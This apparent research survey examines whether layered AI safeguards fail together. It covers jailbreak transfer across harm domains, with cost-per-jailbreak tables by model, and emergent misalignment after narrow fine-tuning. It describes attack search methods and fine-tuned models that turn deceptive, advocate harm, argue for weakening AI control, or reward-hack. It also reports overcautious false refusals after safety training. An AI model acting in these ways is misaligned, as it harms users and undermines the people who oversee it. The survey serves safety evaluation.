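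A developer would need strong evidence to rely on negative correlation between failures. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They still expected using different methods to be better than repeating one, provided the methods were equally reliable. If the second method is much weaker, it may miss more of the first method's failures than another system built with the first method would.

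The table compares these models for layers that each miss 10% of requests, using the values of φ, β and difficulty from the examples above.

| Relationship between the layers | Two layers both miss | Three layers all miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | 0.19% | Depends on the third layer |
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% |
| Shared cause, β = 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.07% |
| φ = 0.4 for each pair | 4.6% | Between 0% and 4.6% |
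| Difficulty varies between requests | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Complete overlap | 10% | 10% |

For two layers, the highest joint rate is more than 50 times the lowest.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two US universities each write the same program from one specification. The program was part of a simple anti-missile system and had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 randomly generated tests. They used a different set of tests for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same errors from all of them.

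They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a trusted reference program and counted any difference as a failure. The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about seven in 10,000.

At least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while multiplying the individual failure rates predicts about 126. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the prediction, so chance could not plausibly explain the difference. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

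Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it fail in borderline cases. More than one student also wrote a test for whether three points lie on a straight line that allowed for an angle of zero but not one of 180 degrees. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some inputs are hard for almost everyone.

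Littlewood and colleagues observe that people often cite the experiment as a reason not to use several versions, although it also showed a benefit. Knight and Leveson calculated how every possible group of three programs would have performed by majority vote. On average, these groups failed on about four inputs in 100,000, less than a tenth of the rate for a single program. Diversity therefore helped a great deal, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, which would have given a rate of about one in a million. Some groups of three also did worse than some single programs.

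The result led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who had promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual development process and too little testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment, with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

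In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test for independence. In their own programs, faults that looked unrelated had often caused failures on the same input. They added that the UCLA team had never tested its programs for statistical independence. Knight and Leveson's programs had also failed much less often than those in an earlier UCLA experiment, although the two researchers conceded that the earlier experiment might have used harder inputs.

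A NASA team led by David Eckhardt ran another study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with 20 programs from four universities. John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, this study also showed that the programs did not fail independently. Redundancy again helped, as groups of three failed on about two inputs in 10,000, compared with 60 for single programs.

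The NASA result makes it hard to blame the original finding on one careless experiment. It does not show how large the effect would be elsewhere, because all of these studies used students and fairly small programs. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had tested.

### Using the formulas for AI safeguards

The φ formula and the limits on joint failure are arithmetic, so they apply to AI safeguards unchanged. Eckhardt and Lee's result also applies, so layers that share no design or training data may still fail together.

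Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with the original technique, writing many versions of a program from one specification, because language models have made programs so cheap to write. Nogueira and colleagues found dependence among AI-written programs much like that among the students' programs.

Cheap models may also make θ easier to estimate. Littlewood and colleagues thought that developers could rarely estimate it, because doing so requires many separately written programs for one task. An AI developer could run dozens of guard classifiers on the same request and count how many miss it. But if many of those classifiers come from the same few base models, the count will reflect those models' weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the request.

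The beta-factor model is harder to transfer to AI because β should be estimated from a record of past failures. Nuclear regulators have records from many plants, and even they struggle with sparse data. AI developers have few comparable records, and they replace models and classifiers so often that last year's failures may be a poor guide to this year's system. Developers can use a value such as 0.1 to test how sensitive an argument is to shared causes, but they would be guessing if they used it as an estimate.

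Developers can avoid choosing a model of dependence by testing the whole stack. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence at the far lower failure rates required of life-critical software. An automated test of AI safeguards can feasibly check for a failure rate of one in 1,000, but the calculation requires test requests that resemble the ones the system will receive in use.

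Attackers make that requirement difficult to meet because they choose the requests. In the example where one request in ten is hard to recognise, an attacker who learned which requests were hard could send only those. Each layer would then miss 91% of them, and 83% would get past two layers. φ is zero among these requests because they are all equally difficult and the layers fail independently on each one. A low φ therefore doesn't indicate safety if the marginal failure rates are high. φ also depends partly on the mix of requests, so an attacker can change it by changing the mix.

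Probability is still useful against deliberate attackers. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that even if an attacker knows exactly what they are doing, the defender doesn't know when the next successful attack will come. They recommend treating the first successful use of a weakness separately from later ones, because attackers may reuse it heavily once it has worked. They also consider probability models useful for comparing designs when nobody can estimate the numbers accurately, since one design may be better across a wide range of plausible values. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, add the attacker's effort to the model.

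Even the simple upper limit on joint failure depends on the choice of requests. If a guard classifier misses 1% of ordinary harmful requests, it limits the joint failure rate to 1% only for similar requests. If attackers can find requests that it misses half the time, the limit it sets for those requests is 50%.

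## When safeguards are bypassed in one harm domain, do they fail in the others?

Jailbreaks often work in more than one harm domain, but some models resist them in biology while failing in almost every other domain. Most of the evidence comes from searches for universal jailbreaks, a term that testers define in different ways.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the safeguards of most leading developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of malicious requests to a given model. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in California, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

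A jailbreak can meet either definition without working in a second domain. FAR.AI chose domains that correspond to different kinds of attacker, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with its chief executive, Adam Gleave. Someone building ransomware has little need for a jailbreak to work on biological requests too. But a developer has to compare domains to find out whether its safeguards share a weakness.

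### Jailbreaks that work in several domains

By the time of its report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, so specialists could bypass each system's safeguards in at least one domain. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. These results don't show that a jailbreak that works in one domain also works in others, because one that worked only on biological requests could still count as universal.

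Timm and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In June and July 2026 they tested models from four companies on requests involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, explosives, and cyber harms. They built 1,500 jailbreaks, mostly from publicly known techniques. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. The team tested the models through the developers' commercial interfaces, so a jailbreak had to get past the developer's classifiers as well as the model's refusals.

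Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's 500 combinations yielded 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one domain, while many of the red-teamer's worked in three or more. None worked in biology.

Some of this difference is expected because the red-teamer's jailbreaks were more successful overall. Against Grok 4.5, about 77% of them were universal in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random jailbreaks. If the four vulnerable domains were equally easy to break and failed independently, almost none of the random jailbreaks would work in three or more domains, but about 45 of the red-teamer's would. Only a count well above 45 would suggest that the domains fail together.

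Safeguard failures in different domains are probably linked in part because some bypass techniques are more effective than others. Timm and colleagues found a few techniques that raised success rates in every domain and others that helped only in some. Techniques that work in every domain would make failures cluster, much as hard inputs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak. The technical report gives $58 as the average cost, for Grok 4.5, of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. The group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), instead describes the $58 as the cost of an attack that worked in every domain tested, and gives $24 for cyber alone. The $58 can't be the cost of breaking all five domains, because nobody found a universal jailbreak for biology.

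Timm and colleagues made a second estimate that accounts for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The table shows the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain. "Over $14,200" means they found none and are 95% confident that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least that much.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
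|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Grok 4.5's safeguards were weakest in cyber by the simple average, but by this estimate cyber was the strongest of the four domains where they failed. Biology was the exception by both methods.

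### Why biology held when other domains failed

A comparison of two Grok models shows that safeguards can improve in one domain without improving in the others. Ten of the red-teamer's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none were for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so.

The zero for biology may overstate the protection. When Timm and colleagues checked their automated grading against human judgements, it had missed 20 of 60 real successes in biology, the highest rate of any domain. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. Ten biology jailbreaks reached the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the misses were not spread that evenly, but the grading could still have missed some effective ones.

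AISI's testers found a similar gap when they attacked models by hand. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) reported that the testers needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting against particular kinds of misuse, though he called attack time a "pretty rough metric".

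AISI explains that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, may cover only one category of request. A jailbreak that defeats a model's refusals in every domain might therefore still have to get past a classifier in biology, but no comparable safeguard in other domains. AISI adds that a category with few legitimate uses may be easier to defend because blocking it inconveniences fewer people.

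Such results don't show whether the refusals themselves failed together, because AISI and FAR.AI attacked complete systems. In a complete system, a biology classifier can hide a weakness that the refusal layer has in every domain. If that classifier were removed or bypassed, jailbreaks that already work on cyber requests might also work on biology requests.

Domains can also share safeguards outside the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a shared monitor design for biological, chemical and cyber requests, with some safeguards specific to each domain. A flaw in the shared design could weaken monitoring in all three domains.

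FAR.AI's leaderboard doesn't cover persuasion, where models have sometimes complied without a jailbreak. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, also from FAR.AI, notes that many leading models had earlier complied readily when asked to persuade people to commit a crime. In this follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved and Gemini had become worse. If a model already complies with a plain request, testing whether a cyber jailbreak also works for persuasion can't show whether the safeguards share weaknesses.

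### Results for the strongest models of 2026

Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 withstood all of FAR.AI's jailbreaks. But Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts the jailbreak after seeing how the model responds.

Other testers have jailbroken two of these four models. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a later universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both findings concern cyber, so they don't show whether the same jailbreaks would have worked for biology.

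Training can also improve several domains at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refused at high rates across a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biological, violence and cyber risks, and did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had learned to resist more than familiar attacks. But the comparison favours Astra because OpenAI had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models. If the same training strengthens refusals in all three areas, a flaw in it could plausibly weaken all three.

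### How a cyber jailbreak took two models offline

A safeguard failure in one domain can also affect the others, even if their safeguards still work. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and Anthropic offered it only to trusted partners for defensive cyber work. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers.

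The alleged jailbreak was narrow. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had only led Fable 5 to do routine defensive work.

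The public account of the incident comes largely from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. SiliconANGLE (2026) linked the order to an announcement by Davies on 9 June that AISI had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, whereas Anthropic's later timeline attributes the order to the Amazon report. On 30 June the company said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

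The allegation was about cyber safeguards, but the order applied to whole models, so people using Fable 5 for unrelated work lost access too. Anthropic's cyber-specific fix was to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

If a failure in any domain can take a product offline, the company needs to know the chance that at least one domain fails. As in the earlier three-domain example, that chance is higher when the domains fail independently than when they tend to fail together.

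After the incident, Anthropic proposed a way to score the severity of jailbreaks. One criterion, breadth, is the number of distinct offensive tasks a technique works for. A cyber jailbreak could score highly on breadth without anyone having tried it in biology. Anthropic also has separate reporting channels for the two domains. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, whereas people must be accepted into the company's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks and sign an agreement. Evidence that one technique works in both domains could therefore be split between two programmes.

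### The missing conditional probability

None of these results gives the conditional probability P(B | C), the share of successful cyber jailbreaks that also succeed in biology. A developer would compare it with P(B), the share of all attempted jailbreaks that succeed in biology. If the two are equal, success in cyber does not predict success in biology. If P(B | C) is much higher, safeguards in the two domains tend to fail together.

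Searches for jailbreaks that work in every domain can't be used to estimate P(B | C), the probability that a technique that works in cyber also works in biology, because they select for transfer. Suppose testers try 1,000 techniques, of which 100 work in cyber, 100 in biology and 10 in both. P(B | C) is 10%, the same as the overall success rate in biology, so success in one domain is independent of success in the other. But if the testers report only the ten techniques that work in both, every published jailbreak will transfer. Searches within a single domain can't measure transfer either, because nobody tries the successful jailbreaks in other domains.

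Attack times don't give the conditional probability either. Davies's comparison shows that biology was harder to break, but not whether the same techniques worked in both domains. Suppose 100 of 1,000 techniques work in cyber and only three work in biology. Then P(B | C), the share of cyber jailbreaks that also work in biology, can't exceed 3%. But P(C | B) could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because all three biology jailbreaks might work in cyber, or none might. A biology jailbreak could be a strong warning about cyber even if most cyber jailbreaks fail in biology.

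To measure these probabilities, testers would choose techniques before seeing any results, then try each one in every domain against the same version of a system. They would record both failures and successes, and count near-copies as one technique. They would also need to know how often the model complies without a jailbreak. If 100 distinct techniques succeeded in cyber, an estimate of 10% for P(B | C) would have a margin of error of about six percentage points.

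Timm and colleagues have collected data that could give a first estimate of how closely the domains are linked. They ran all 1,500 jailbreaks in all five domains before dropping the ones that did badly. The 1,000 random combinations are especially useful because nobody chose them for their ability to transfer. However, this first stage used only eight requests per domain, and a jailbreak passed if it worked on at least four. A jailbreak that would work on 40% of requests in the long run has a 41% chance of passing. Random error of this kind would tend to make the domains look less closely linked than they are.

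Larger tests are feasible. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. But if no jailbreak succeeds, as in FAR.AI's test of Fable 5, researchers can't estimate the probability that a jailbreak that works for cyber requests also works for biological ones, because they have no successful cyber jailbreaks to try.

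An experiment with adaptive attackers could test this under conditions closer to real misuse. One group of red-teamers would receive a working cyber jailbreak and try to adapt it to biology, while a second group of similar skill would start without one. If the first group needed one hour to bypass the biology safeguards and the second needed five, the cyber failure would have removed most of the protection in biology, even if the original jailbreak never worked there without changes.

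## Does training on one narrow subject spread to other harm domains?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject often changes its behaviour in unrelated subjects, but the size of the change varies widely between models and kinds of harm. In a comparison of eight open-weight models, help with weapons increased less than any other misbehaviour. Few studies measure cyberattack or persuasion directly.

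Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so any damage to its safeguards reaches every later user, whereas a jailbreak works only in the conversations where someone uses it. A developer who adapts a model for one purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards in several harm domains at once, without any attacker.

### Losing refusals and becoming misaligned

Fine-tuning a model, even on harmless data, can weaken its refusals of harmful requests, as Wang, Hu and colleagues showed in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026). Somebody still has to make the request, and the developer's classifiers and account checks may still stop it.

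Emergent misalignment is different because the model gives harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. Account checks don't protect against this, since the user has done nothing suspicious.

If a fine-tuned model explains how to make a weapon, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model has merely stopped refusing or has become harmful more generally. The first experiment on emergent misalignment used ordinary questions, which distinguish the two better.

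### The insecure-code experiment

In an experiment released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, only on code with security flaws. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity.

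Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open-ended questions. A second language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence cutoff excluded gibberish. The team also reported that the model's scores on certain standard ability tests had not dropped much, so the harmful answers were not simply the result of a general loss of ability.

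Other researchers have since produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial tips and recommendations for extreme sports. A dataset that teaches a model to profess unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, can also produce it.

### What a misalignment rate depends on

Most of these studies kept the original measurement method, which Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) criticise in detail in *Position*. Many studies use about 50 questions, and some use fewer than ten. The judge's instructions often contain leading phrases, such as one expressing worry that the answer might be harmful.

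Gupta and colleagues scored the same set of answers with different judges and threshold rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Two studies that report rates of 4% and 12% may therefore have observed the same behaviour.

They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on two harmless but strange datasets, one of unpopular tastes and one of toilet humour. Judges rated 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned after training on the first and 4.5% after the second. Gupta and colleagues treat these figures as a baseline, because a rate of around 5% after training on harmful data may reflect the data's strangeness instead of its harmfulness. But the figures could also mean that the effects of narrow training spread so easily that even harmless data can cause misalignment. Either way, researchers need a control model that went through similar training without the harmful content before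 they can attribute misalignment to that content.

Lost competence is another possible confound. Fine-tuning can remove some of a model's earlier abilities and undo some of its safety training, and a less competent model may give bad advice without any general tendency towards harm.

### EMERGE: eight behaviours in eight open models

Domingues and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, then designed the EMERGE benchmark to address these criticisms. It replaces the single rate with eight, for abusive content, hostility to humans, help with CBRN weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

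Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets, producing 104 fine-tuned models. The datasets included insecure code and wrong answers about medicine, law, finance and car repair. They tested each model on up to 3,202 items, about 400 per behaviour, and removed any item on the same subject as the training data. For example, they dropped 51 requests for harmful programs when testing the models trained on insecure code, because writing malware after that training isn't evidence of spread to other subjects.

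Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. The control for insecure code matched it only in subject and format. If training on medical questions caused the harm regardless of the answers, models trained on the controls would show it too.

The score for each behaviour is the increase in its rate as a share of the room it had to increase. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

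(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change in how often the model misbehaves, and 1 means it misbehaves every time after training. A rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. The average shift was 0.233 after harmful training and −0.023 in the controls, so the content of the answers caused most of the change.

The table gives each model's shift averaged over the datasets, first for all eight behaviours and then for three of them.

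| Model | All behaviours | CBRN | Other dangerous content | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.176 | 0.643 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.080 | 0.275 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.036 | 0.172 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.035 | 0.083 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.024 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.053 | 0.088 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.425 |
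| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The rate of harmful answers changed least on average for CBRN, but it still rose sharply in relative terms in two models. It roughly tripled in Ministral, from about 8% before fine-tuning to about 25% afterwards, and roughly doubled in Llama, from 6.5% to about 14%. In the other six models, it rose by five percentage points or less.

Deception increased the most consistently. It had the largest shift in nine of the 13 datasets, and in seven of the eight models it rose by at least a third of the gap between its starting rate and 100%. It also started high. Gemma-4-31B was already deceptive on about 70% of the test items, so a rise of 12 percentage points counts as a shift of 0.425.

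Both results depend on the behaviours that the judges scored least reliably. Domingues and colleagues compared their two judges with one human's labels, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaged over all behaviours, agreement was about 0.6 for both judges. For CBRN it was 0.30 for both, and for deception it was 0.44 and 0.36. Each of these figures comes from only about 22 answers. Random judging errors tend to shrink a measured change, so the true increase in CBRN help may be larger than the table shows.

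Another weakness is that all the deception items come from MASK, a benchmark that Gupta and colleagues criticize for using role-play, which makes it hard to tell deception from following instructions.

EMERGE answers some of the other criticisms well. The ranking of the models barely changed when Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of thresholds, and it was the same with both judges. Lost competence explains little of the result. Harmful training lowered the models' scores on ability tests by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and the shifts were only weakly related to those losses. Ministral is a partial exception because it lost 6.7 points, so some of its very high score may reflect lost ability. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs.

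The benchmark also can't fully separate emergent misalignment from lost refusals. It counts a refusal as good behaviour for CBRN, dangerous content, abuse and hostility to humans, so a model that only stopped refusing would score as misaligned. Domingues and colleagues excluded refusals for the other four behaviours. Those behaviours rose by 0.261 on average, compared with a change of −0.023 in the controls. This is the stronger evidence that something besides refusal changed.

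Of the three harm domains that developers most need to compare, EMERGE measures only CBRN separately. It groups malware requests with other dangerous content and has no score for persuasion. Sycophancy is a poor substitute for persuasion because a sycophantic model agrees with users instead of trying to change their minds.

### Do the behaviours rise together?

Domingues and colleagues also calculated how closely the eight shifts were correlated. They first subtracted each dataset's average, so that a dataset that raised one behaviour in every model would not affect the result. They then found the effective number of dimensions, using the eigenvalues λ of the table of correlations, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction:

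(Σλ)² / Σλ²

The measure would be 1 if all eight behaviours rose and fell together, and 8 if they were unrelated and varied equally. The researchers found a value of 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the behaviour labels at random.

One shared direction accounted for 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours contributed to it. A second direction, mostly deception, accounted for 9.8%, and a third, mostly CBRN, for 4.1%. Deception and CBRN also correlated least with a model's overall shift, at 0.65 and 0.59, while the other six behaviours ranged from 0.74 to 0.92.

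Subtracting the dataset averages leaves mainly differences between models, which can look like strong dependence between kinds of harm. Fine-tuning changed Ministral a great deal and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all, and that alone would make all eight behaviours rise together across the group. The result therefore shows that some models are more easily changed than others. It doesn't show that a single fault inside one model causes all eight behaviours. Testing that would require evidence from the model's internal activity.

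A large shift in one behaviour gives a developer reason to check the rest, though it is a weaker guide to CBRN shifts. Among the eight models trained on insecure code, those with the largest overall shifts didn't tend to have the largest CBRN shifts. The correlation was −0.14, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

A single misalignment rate hides these differences. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 fine-tuned models the original eight questions. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started the field, averaged 0.00 on the original questions, although the training raised discrimination by 0.18.

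### Nearer subjects change more

Training settings explain part of that zero result, because other researchers have produced clear effects by training open models on insecure code. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that such models gave their most harmful answers to prompts that resembled the training data.

Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues measured how closely 822 test prompts resembled the training prompts. They ran both sets through the original model, recorded its internal activity, and calculated how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data. After fine-tuning, the more distant prompts tended to draw less harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Distance probably predicts the harmfulness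 of a single answer less well, because the study averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported results from the best-performing layer of each model.

The format of the data mattered as well as its subject. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer programs with the same content, and turned insecure code into advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average across all the rewritten datasets.

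If distance from the training data limits the spread, a developer could estimate before training which harm domains a new dataset is likely to affect. But Li and colleagues tested this on prompts from a public chatbot site and didn't sort them into harm domains, so their results don't show whether requests about pathogens are near or far from a dataset of malicious code.

Fine-tuning on everyday text can also make a model's code less secure. *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI-written software, reports an experiment in which two model families fine-tuned on such text wrote code with more security flaws, although the code worked at least as well as before. Attackers can exploit these flaws, so this is a cyber risk, but it is different from a model helping someone carry out an attack.

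### Persuasion without a request

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether fine-tuning can make a model try to persuade people without being asked. They removed the instruction to persuade from a benchmark of 600 claims. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and a judge decided whether the model argued for it.

One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on the answers of a stereotypically evil character, and another was trained on about 1,000 truthful arguments on uncontroversial topics. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim.

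| Subject of the claim | Original model | After evil-character training | After truthful-persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 70% | 59% |
| Weakening control over AI | 25% | 59% | 33% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 82% | 4% |

The evil-character model's rate of arguing for true and harmless claims also fell, from 91% to 6%, so it hadn't simply become more argumentative.

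The truthful-persuasion result is more worrying for ordinary developers because a company might well train a sales assistant on honest arguments. Chang and colleagues removed every deceptive argument from the data, yet the model more than doubled its attempts to argue for conspiracy theories. The effect on plainly harmful acts was small, though in one case the model argued that kidnapping and torture might sometimes be necessary.

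Neither half of the experiment tests whether training in one harm domain spreads to persuasion, because the evil-character data was broadly harmful and the truthful arguments were already about persuasion. The study also used only one model and one training run of each kind, and it counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether they would change anyone's mind. Still, it shows that persuasion should be retested after fine-tuning, even when the new data is harmless.

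### When the guard is fine-tuned

Developers sometimes fine-tune a guard classifier too, for example to suit the language used in a hospital. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) trained three guards on 2,000 harmless examples of general instructions. One of them, IBM's Granite Guardian, refused 85% of a small set of harmful prompts before this training. Afterwards it refused none and produced only incoherent text.

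Hossain and colleagues tested a second guard, WildGuard, in 22 harm categories. Its overall rate of harmful answers rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. They write that the rate rose in 14 categories, but their table shows 11 increases, two decreases and nine categories with no change.

Their table gives little support for their further claim that the damage was marginal in categories where WildGuard had started at zero. Two of those six categories stayed at zero, but misinformation and chemical/biological harm each rose to 6.2%, expert advice to 10% and hate speech to 18.8%. The average increase across the six was about seven percentage points, compared with about six in the other 16 categories.

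These figures are imprecise. The percentages imply only 10 or 16 prompts per category, so the increase for chemical and biological harm comes from a single prompt. Results also differed between two categories that cover almost the same subject. The figure for malware and hacking rose from 10% to 40%, while the figure for cybercrime and intrusion stayed at 6.2%.

A more basic problem is that Hossain and colleagues counted how often the guards refused or answered harmful prompts, instead of how accurately the guards labelled them. The experiment shows that harmless training can disrupt a guard badly, but not how many harmful requests the guard would then let through.

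Even so, it points to a plausible common cause of failure. A company that adapts both a model and its guard to the same harmless data might weaken both. Hossain and colleagues tested only the guards, so they did not measure how often a model and guard adapted this way fail together.

### Refusals spread too

Safety training on one subject can also carry over to others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation, such as propaganda and targeted persuasion. Its refusal rate for those requests rose from 9.5% to 84.8%. Unsafe answers also fell from 26.3% to 0.1% on three general benchmarks of harmful requests, which the training hadn't covered.

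But the model also started refusing harmless requests. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 2% to 74%. A model that refuses almost anything alarming will do well on every test of harmful requests, even if it can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that they can't separate the safety gain from this increase in false refusals.

Some of the gain may remain after a developer corrects the false refusals. In another version of the training, which included harmless requests with helpful answers, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced answers taken from elsewhere with ones the model had written itself. False refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while unsafe answers increased only modestly. They also added pairs of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless. Wrongful refusals of the harmless requests fell from 33% to 4%, while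 refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%.

The general benchmark results are averages, so they don't show whether training on persuasion helped equally with cyber and biological requests. But they suggest that refusal in this model works partly as a control shared across domains, so weakening it in one could weaken it in others.

### What is known about frontier models

Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, so it isn't confined to small open models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) later reported it in production reinforcement learning, after models learned to exploit flaws in how the training scored them. Neither paper reports separate rates for cyberattack, biological weapons and persuasion, and developers have since replaced the models studied in both.

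The two newest models in EMERGE, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, which is mildly encouraging. Size made no clear difference among models from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, so the results show no simple size trend to extrapolate to larger models.

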